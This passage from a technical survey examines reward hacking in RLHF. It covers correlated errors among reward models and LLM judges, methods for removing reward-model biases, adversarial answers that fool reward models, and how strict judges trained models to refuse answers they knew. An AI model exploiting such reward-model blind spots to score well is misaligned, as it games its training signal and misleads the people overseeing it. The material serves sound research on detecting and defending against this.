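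Outside information can also improve the reward. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but included the correct answer in some of the evaluator's prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10 per cent of the prompts contained the answer, and declined slightly but did not collapse when only 1 per cent did. Such a small share may be enough because the reward is a logarithm. An evaluator with the correct answer in its prompt can give "Yes" a probability near zero when a solution is wrong, and the logarithm turns that into a very large penalty.

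### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first tested a panel of four reward models. One was based on Gemma, one on Mistral and two on DeBERTa, an older Microsoft network. A Llama-based reward model outside the panel provided the reference score. The panel's effective number of members was 1.6 on answers from one small language model and 1.5 on answers from another.

Using the four-member panel instead of one of the DeBERTa models reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer at K = 32 by 33 and 46 per cent for the two language models, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10 and 16 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from which models were added rather than how many. By the paper's own argument, these figures are also uncertain because they rely on a single reference. The effective number would look too low if the reference made independent errors, and too high if it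 shared errors with the panel.

A second test avoided both problems. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible panels of five reward models, checking solutions to GSM8K problems against the known answers. The panel of five chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often, on average, than single models did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The rule for combining the five scores made no reliable difference when the panel chose from 32 solutions to each of 120 problems.

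| Rule | Problems with a correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on other problems | 7.5% |
| CARE | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the measured correlations | 10.8% |

The difference between 10.0 and 10.8 per cent is a single problem. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems, but every rule chose a wrong solution for most of those. The solutions came from a model with 360 million parameters, and only 3 per cent of them were correct. Solutions from a stronger model might give different results.

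The researchers also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for a real panel. The guarantee was valid in all 855 settings but useless in every one. With 80 pairs of solutions, they had to allow a margin of 0.61 for sampling error, but the variance they wanted to measure was typically 0.017. A useful guarantee would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

Good outside checks are hardest to find for open-ended tasks, where developers most need learned reward models. Two outside reward models from different families ranked answers to maths problems somewhat alike (rank correlation 0.42), but on open-ended prompts they tended to rank them in opposite orders (−0.21). At least one of the models must have been a poor measure of quality, and the scores don't show which one.

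### When a growing ensemble does approach the truth

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training on an ensemble approaches training on a perfect reward as the ensemble grows, which seems to contradict all this.

The proof has two steps. The first concerns any single proxy reward, and shows that the true reward lost by training on it is at most

C · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the proxy).

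The constant C depends on the weight of the KL penalty, and the error is measured on answers from the starting policy. The second step applies this to the mean of n independently trained reward models. If each model's score for every answer equals the true reward on average, the error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the lost reward shrinks with it.

"On average" here means across all the ways training could have turned out, for example with different seeds. Suppose the average score is instead the true reward plus a bias δ, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of s. The root-mean-square error from averaging n models is then √(δ² + s²/n). With δ = 0.5 and s = 1, the error is 1.12 for one model, 0.67 for five and 0.51 for a hundred, and it can't fall below 0.5 however many models are averaged.

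The two papers therefore differ in whether they assume that the reward models are unbiased. Independence alone doesn't rule out a shared bias, since models trained from different seeds count as independent in the theorem even if they all learn to favour long answers. Afrin and Shihab compare errors across answers, so this bias appears as correlation in their framework, because all the models overrate long answers and underrate short ones. The bias δ in one theory corresponds to the shared error c in the other. When that term is zero, both theories predict that the variance of the mean falls as 1/n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list systematic bias as an open question.

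Drawing the members from many developers would change what δ is, because averaging would mostly remove biases peculiar to one developer's models and leave those common to nearly all models. How much a varied panel can help therefore depends on how much different developers' models have in common, which several studies have measured.

### How alike the errors of different families are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

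Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

A judge tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overestimated the accuracy of nearly every model weaker than itself.

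Later studies measured judges directly and applied the formula for the effective number to their right and wrong verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight judges with recent frontier models on preference data. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt that labelled products for online shops.

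| Panel | Members | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same judges on RewardBench (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Models and prompts for product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
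| Six frontier and five open-weight models, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

*RoPoLL* (2026) reports even lower figures, with a ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 effective members for a pool of thirteen judges. But it appears to use correlations between the judges' scores, which also reflect agreement about which answers really are good.

Choosing judges from different families helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was usefully lower between families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but in Kohli's panel the gap was smaller, at 0.39 and 0.44. The most similar pair in that panel, Claude and Gemini, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason before answering also lowered it to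 1.9, apparently because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. By the same measure, groups of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, although this estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable.

The three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study were right on about 92 per cent of the RewardBench pairs, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The error correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, partly because their error rates differ. A judge that is wrong 11 per cent of the time and one that is wrong 34 per cent of the time can't have an error correlation above about 0.5, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake of the stronger, but 0.07 is far below that limit.

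Part of the correlation could come from the test questions instead of the judges, because errors cluster on pairs that are hard for every judge. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the open-weight judges' results to measure it, and the correlation between frontier judges on RewardBench barely changed. Wrong labels in the test could also create correlation, since judges that all answer correctly would all be marked wrong. This would affect the most accurate judges most, because they make few real errors.

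### More independence does not always mean more accuracy

A high effective number does not show that a panel is good, since judges that flipped coins would be perfectly independent but useless. On RewardBench, the mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8 and its majority vote was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, while the three frontier judges had an effective number of only 1.4 but reached 93.3 per cent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the frontier judges had less of an advantage individually, and the mixed panel was more accurate, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent.

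Panels also differ in whether they beat their best member. Kohli's nine judges reached 92.7 per cent on RewardBench by majority vote, but the best judge alone reached 95.5 per cent. Two standard methods of weighting the votes also gave 92.7 per cent. A third method, based on the correlations between the judges' errors, gained about 1.4 points on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than every individual judge. A panel can still be the safer choice when a developer has no correct labels to show which judge is best.

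Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Kohli's judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 sentence pairs, and 9.1 per cent of these verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer to difficult science questions with high confidence, but it used only 46 questions, too few for a firm conclusion.

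The average correlation between judges' errors also does not determine how often all the judges are wrong together. If three judges are each wrong on half the questions and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5 per cent of the questions. But the correlation between every pair can also be zero when the number of wrong judges is always odd, in which case all three are wrong on 25 per cent of the questions, or always even, in which case all three are never wrong together.

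*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the difference with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of competition maths problems, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. The measured figure rests on only 17 problems, and the models were answering questions rather than judging answers. But the distinction between pairwise correlation and failure of the whole panel matters for reward hacking, because optimisation moves a policy towards answers that the whole panel overrates.

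### A shared doubt that passed into the trained model

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how an error shared by the judges passes to the model trained on their rewards. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

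At their normal setting, the judges accepted too many wrong answers, so the researchers made them stricter. One judge then accepted only answers that it rated above 98 per cent likely to be correct. It no longer accepted Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, because it rated that answer at 96 per cent.

The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but this judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of the 187 other former-state capitals it had been able to name, including those of Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Training hadn't erased the answers, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the ones it had refused.

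To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on the twelve training answers, using verdicts from a less strict version of the same judge. Llama refused 5 per cent of questions about the other capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90 per cent when all twelve were rejected.

Judges from four laboratories tended to reject the same correct answers, so a panel did not solve the problem. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. The majority vote of five equally strict judges, used as the reward, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The models trained on it refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals they had known.

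The usual measurements didn't reveal the loss. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models whose correct answers had been rejected at random, matching the two groups by how often they said "I don't know". Across all new questions, the first group withheld a known answer on 25.5 of every 100 questions and the second on 26.6. Only the separate test on capitals showed that the models trained by strict judges had stopped answering almost an entire category of questions.

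## Removing the biases of a single reward model

When every reward model in an ensemble shares an error, developers can correct it in each model. They first need examples of the error, which they cannot get from the ensemble's own scores.

### Finding the errors

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test built from 1,203 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is sound, and the other contains a deliberate flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw include invented authority, missing steps in the reasoning, removed caveats, answers to a slightly different question, and polished writing that hides a mistake.

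Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the sound answers, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add a flaw, and three law students checked the results. The flawed versions were about 1 per cent longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain much of the outcome. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test.

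Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher than the flawed one in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs. Five of the eight did worse than chance on at least one kind of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, had the lowest score on any one kind, scoring the sound answer higher only 21.4 per cent of the time when the flawed answer had lost its caveats, yet it made no mistakes on one kind of broken reasoning. Size was a poor guide to accuracy, since a 20-billion-parameter model scored 79.9 per cent overall and one with 3 billion scored 82.8.

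Many of these errors are not shared across models. For each kind of flaw, at most two of the eight models were wrong more than half the time, so a panel of models from different families might outvote some of the errors. But the published rates don't show how often the models fail on the same pairs.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting quotation marks around the text. They tested ten leading reward models, three of them generative, on the altered pairs. Models of all types and sizes lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance.

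One alteration exposed a flaw in RewardBench. In its maths pairs, the correct solution always gives the final answer in a typeset box, and the wrong one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95 per cent to as little as 73 per cent, so the reward models had apparently been judging the format as well as the maths.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and a paraphrase of it, ỹ. If s is the human rating of the answer, the loss is

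(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², with α = 10.

On difficult chat questions, the alterations lowered accuracy from 70.6 to 54.1 per cent for an ordinary reward model and from 66.4 to 57.7 per cent for the new one. The new model's drop was about half as large, but roughly half of that difference came from its lower starting accuracy. The training also helped with alterations the model had never seen. When Llama 3 70B compared answers obtained with the two reward models, those from the new one won up to 59 per cent of the time.

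This kind of training can remove only biases that a paraphrase disrupts. A paraphrase of a long answer is usually long too, so the training would probably leave in place the length bias that remained in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

### Editing the scoring layer

Liu and colleagues propose HARVE, a repair that changes only the last layer of a reward model. That layer is a linear head with weights w, and it scores an answer as w · h, where h is the network's representation of the answer.

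For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds of legal and policy flaw on which it did worst, with roughly 20 training pairs for each. They kept the pairs where the model had preferred the flawed answer, subtracted the sound answer's h from the flawed answer's, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in which answers move when they fool the model. If P is the projection onto all the directions found this way, the new weights are

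w_new = w − α · P · w.

Suppose h has two numbers, one for accuracy and one for boldness, and w = (1, 2). A sound answer with h = (3, 1) scores 5, and a flawed one with h = (2, 3) scores 8. Subtracting the sound answer's h from the flawed one's gives (−1, 2). With α = 1, the new weights are (1.6, 0.8) and both answers score 5.6. With α = 1.25, the weights are (1.75, 0.5), and the sound answer scores 5.75 while the flawed one scores 5.0.

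In general, α = 1 only brings the fooled pairs to a tie on average, so reversing the ranking takes a larger α. Liu and colleagues selected strengths from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, an answer loses 1.5 times what it used to gain from moving in that direction, so the edit replaces the original bias with a larger, opposite one.

The table shows how often each model preferred the sound answer. "Fine-tuned" is the better of two versions that Liu and colleagues trained further on a mix of ordinary preference data and flawed pairs.

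| Reward model | Target flaws, original | Target flaws, fine-tuned | Target flaws, HARVE | Other flaws, original | Other flaws, HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B | 53.2% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 58.9% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| GRM, 3B | 46.5% | 54.3% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 75.1% | 76.9% | 92.4% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 76.5% |
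| FsfairX, 8B | 57.5% | 71.5% | 87.0% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Skywork, 8B | 65.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 73.2% | 75.4% | 88.4% | 82.8% | 80.9% |

HARVE did best on the target flaws every time. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 over fine-tuning, though the figures in their table average 24.0 and 16.6. Three of the eight models got slightly worse on the other flaws, although they write that all eight improved.

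On RM-Bench, a separate test, the average accuracy of seven models changed by between −0.1 and +6.5 points, and RM-Mistral's rose by 20.7. Some of these averages combine gains and losses. GRM's accuracy rose from 31.8 to 64.3 per cent on chat but fell from 36.2 to 28.9 per cent on maths. Liu and colleagues also took RM-Bench results into account when they chose α, so RM-Bench is not a fully independent check.

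The edit does more than remove a preference for long answers. Liu and colleagues estimated a "style" direction by comparing the longest and shortest of the sound answers. Removing only this direction lowered average accuracy on the target flaws by 0.8 points, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points.

HARVE needs no retraining and adds no compute to scoring, but it requires access to the network's internals and examples of a flaw the developer already knows about. GPT-5-mini wrote the flaws in both the training and test pairs for the target categories, so the edit may partly reflect that model's rewriting habits.

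### Separating the request from incidental features

A developer may not know which biases a reward model has. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make the reward depend more on whether the answer does what the prompt asks. They treat an answer as the sum of a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't, such as padding or flattery.

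To measure the first part, they train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Four recipes for bread will all mention flour and an oven, but perhaps only one will compliment the user. A decoder that has to recover the request from any of them therefore learns to rely on the flour and oven. The decoder works with internal representations from Llama 3 8B instead of the text. Its squared error, s, is low when the answer fits the prompt.

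This error enters the reward model's training loss:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k · (s⁺ − s⁻) ).

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 points above the other. Under the ordinary loss, the size of the gradient on the score difference is 0.18. If the preferred answer fits the prompt better, so that the added term is −0.5, the gradient grows to 0.27 and the model learns more from the pair. If the preferred answer fits worse and the term is +0.5, the gradient shrinks to 0.12. In theory, the trained model's score equals the ordinary score minus k · s.

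The decoder rated the original answer a better fit than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 per cent of 300 pairs. Its ratings matched people's preferences between two answers only 48.7 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, so the decoder adds information that the preference labels don't contain.

With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs containing answers to other prompts, reached 85.9 per cent. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.5 per cent and the newer method scored 74.5.

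Tests with rewritten answers show the effect on bias more directly. Lu and colleagues made a long and a short version of the same helpful answer. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model chose the short version 24.6 per cent of the time, and the new model chose it 48.0 per cent of the time, close to an even split. When both versions were long but one drifted off topic, the ordinary model did no better than chance, while the new model chose the relevant version 64.2 per cent of the time.

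In best-of-8 selection, the length-corrected win rate rose only slightly, from 48.3 to 49.9 per cent, while the uncorrected rate stayed at 41.0 per cent. The selected answers became about 3 per cent shorter.

Some requests should be refused, but the decoder treats refusals as off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switched off the extra term for the most extreme 7 per cent of training pairs, but accuracy on safety still fell slightly. The method can also favour answers that are relevant but false. An answer that merely restates the question would probably score well too, and best-of-8 is too weak a search to show whether a policy would learn to give such answers.

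*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tests a related approach on reWordBench. The approach generates extra training answers by changing attributes that should affect quality.

### Training on adversarial answers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for unknown errors by training a policy to find them. The policy's task is to write answers that one reward model, R₁, scores highly and a second, R₂, scores very low. Its reward is

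R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt,

and a much lower value otherwise. Both models' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The weight λ in R₁ − λR₂ has to be well above 1. Suppose one answer scores 5 under R₁ and 2 under R₂, and another scores 1 and −2. With λ = 1, both get a reward of 3, even though the first is probably good, since both models score it positively. With λ = 10, the first gets −15 and the second 21, so the policy is rewarded for answers like the second. In a test with a reference reward model, equal weights cut the success rate from 93 to 16 per cent.

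The method relies on disagreement, which Gleave and Irving had found to be a weak guide to error. Bukharin and colleagues found the same for ordinary answers, where the correlation between this weighted disagreement and the reference score was −0.05, but for the adversarial answers it was −0.70. Large disagreement therefore helps find bad answers, even though small differences in it are a poor guide to quality.

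The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the adversarial answer was worse than the alternative in 100 per cent of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83 per cent for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79 per cent for its 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter model gave high scores to text without punctuation. Language models were less reliable judges than people. Llama 405B agreed that the adversarial answer was worse in only 24 per cent of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model.

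Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each adversarial answer with an ordinary answer that scores above average and labeling the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the adversarial answers resemble one another.

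Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with RRM or an ensemble. The best quality reached in the test with a reference model was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent, which would not have revealed the improvement. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

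Adversarial training does not find errors that all the reward models share. If R₁ and R₂ both overrate long answers, the policy gets no reward for writing them. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, which suggests that most of the errors found were specific to one model and that a varied ensemble might have corrected them.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

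All these repairs assume that removing one bias from a reward model makes it a better training target. *Reward Bias Substitution* challenges this with an experiment on length. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the answer, with four random seeds per setting.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
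|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct answers on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a complete success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

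The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models favour confident answers. They call this bias substitution. The evidence for a harmful side effect is stronger than for this mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from additional wrong answers. The damage also varied greatly between seeds. At the highest penalty, the 95 per cent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

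A simplified model from the paper shows how substitution can happen. Suppose the reward gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of confidence, and that in the starting policy's answers each has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ. With a KL penalty weight of 1, training raises average confidence by 1 + ρ. The ρ comes from the reward for length, which also changes anything correlated with length. If the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by 1, which is a larger increase than before if ρ is negative.

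The correction doubles the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 1 when longer answers are more hesitant (ρ = −0.5), and reduces it from 1.5 to 1 when longer answers are more confident (ρ = 0.5). A test on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because ρ describes the policy's answers, not the test set.

The paper proves a general version of this. A correction can succeed without side effects, succeed with a side effect, shift the policy to another bias, or remove something useful. All four outcomes can look identical on a fixed test set, even one that includes each answer's true quality.

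They also retested two published length corrections, using five reward models and best-of-64. One correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length, pooled across all prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and there the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The length-corrected win rate fell with two of the reward models and rose with two others.

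### Testing the correction on the policy's answers

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model by using it for best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, then comparing the answers with those obtained from the uncorrected model. The comparison should cover true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even if the correction targeted only one of them. Because the outcome depends on the starting policy, the paper recommends running the test on at least two policies of different origin.

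They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. If quality falls, a developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, that suggests the correction removed something informative.

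None of the 30 published works surveyed, including Eisenstein and colleagues' work on ensembles, reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* was among the few that measured anything besides quality in the selected answers. It found that refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common than with the uncorrected reward model.

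The survey does not cover HARVE, causal decomposition or adversarial training, and none of them has passed such a test. Liu and colleagues did not use their edited reward models to select answers or train a policy, so it is unclear what happens when a policy optimises against a bias that the edit has reversed. Lu and colleagues did select answers, but they used a single base policy, and length was the only other feature they tracked. Bukharin and colleagues came closest, with full reinforcement learning runs and several judges. They checked that the answers did not grow much longer, but did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

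## Keeping the reward reliable as the policy changes

A corrected reward model can pass a test on the policy's current answers and still fail later, because the policy keeps changing. The KL penalty limits this change. Three newer methods are designed to keep the reward accurate without new labels as the policy changes further.

### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers can still fail on the answers the policy writes later. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the approximation that best fits the answers in the data. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would fit them better.

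Suppose an answer with n details has a quality of 10n − n², which rises up to five details and then falls. The training data contain answers with one, two or three details, which are worth 9, 16 and 21 points. A reward model that can only fit a straight line learns that each detail adds about 6 points, so the policy keeps adding details well past the fifth. More answers with one to three details would produce the same line. Answers with six, seven or eight details are worth 24, 21 and 16 points, and a line fitted to those would fall by 4 points per detail.

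One remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds, with new comparisons for 1,000 instructions each time. In most versions of the procedure, the gains shrank after the third round, and in all versions a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

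### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues keep the old labels and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If π₁ is the starting policy and π the current one, the weight of a pair is

w = [π(y⁺|x) / π₁(y⁺|x)] · [π(y⁻|x) / π₁(y⁻|x)],

and the reward model minimises the average of −w · log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here are two pairs whose answers have become more or less probable during training.

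| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 10% → 20% | 10% → 30% | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Pair B | 20% → 10% | 20% → 5% | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |

Pair A now counts 48 times as much as pair B. As the number of pairs grows, the reward model trained with these weights approaches the best available one for the current policy. But the guarantee of how close it gets weakens in proportion to the largest weight and improves only with about the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight is 100, the same guarantee requires roughly 10,000 times as many pairs as it would if the largest weight were 1.

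With real text, the weights are far more extreme. If every token in two 50-token answers becomes 10 per cent more probable, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments, which turns 14,000 into 1.01. This keeps a few pairs from dominating training but also removes most of the correction the theory requires.

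They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers the policy generated. At each retraining, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. The table shows how often it scored the policy's answer higher than a reference answer from the dataset.

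| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Direct preference optimisation | Reweighting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Short instructions, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Short instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

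The gains were large on summaries and small on instructions. Only the first row is an average over several seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL reference, not from the weights. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6 per cent of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method raised it to 71.7. That last gain of about 4 points was measured with only one seed, and results for the full method varied by about 2 points between seeds. Ackermann and colleagues also did not test a reward model retrained without weights. Because the weights were so close to 1, some of the remaining gain could come from replacing a reward model whose particular errors the policy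 had learned to exploit.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. They think moving the reference helps because it steers the policy towards flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. Penalising the size of the policy's gradient has the same effect and worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments. Their theory doesn't cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong.

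### A pessimistic last layer in place of an ensemble

Xiaoying Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) present AdvPO in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. The method uses a single reward model to detect unfamiliar answers, which an ensemble can detect through disagreement among its models.

Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues write the score as φ · e, where e is the network's representation of the answer and φ holds the last layer's weights. They treat e as reliable, because it draws on extensive pretraining, and look for errors in φ, which depends on the preference data. They summarise the data in a matrix and use it to estimate the uncertainty of a score:

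M = λI + Σ e eᵀ, summed over every answer in the preference data

uncertainty = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

Here λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the size of the uncertainty. Suppose e has two numbers, one for detail and one for emojis. The training answers contain plenty of detail but few emojis, so M's diagonal entries are 100 for detail and 4 for emojis, and its other entries are zero. With b = 1, the uncertainty is √(4/100) = 0.2 for an answer with e = (2, 0) and √(4/4) = 1 for one with e = (0, 2).

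An infinite ensemble of last layers whose weights varied around φ with covariance b²M⁻¹ would give the same number, so the developer gets the ensemble's spread without training any of its members. The developer inverts M only once for the whole run. Each answer then takes one matrix multiplication, which uses little compute compared with running the network.

Building M requires all the preference data, so a developer who downloads a reward model without its data can't use the method. The publisher could solve this by releasing M without the data. Another weakness is that M counts each answer separately, although the labels depend only on the difference between two answers. If both answers in every training pair contain the same number of emojis, M treats emojis as familiar even though the labels contain no information about them.

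The variance penalty used with ensembles lowers each answer's score separately. AdvPO instead looks for one set of last-layer weights that makes the policy's answers look as bad as possible on average. It compares them with reference answers, such as those that annotators preferred, and considers only weights φ′ in a confidence region around φ, where (φ′ − φ)ᵀ M (φ′ − φ) ≤ b². If g is the average e of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers, the policy's pessimistic advantage over the references is

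φ · g − b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

In the example, let φ = (1, 1) and g = (2, 2). The policy scores 4 points above the references under the ordinary reward model and 2.98 points above them under the pessimistic version. The worst-case weights are about 0.98 for detail and 0.51 for emojis, so the method nearly halves the reward for emojis, the unfamiliar feature, and barely changes the reward for detail, the familiar one.

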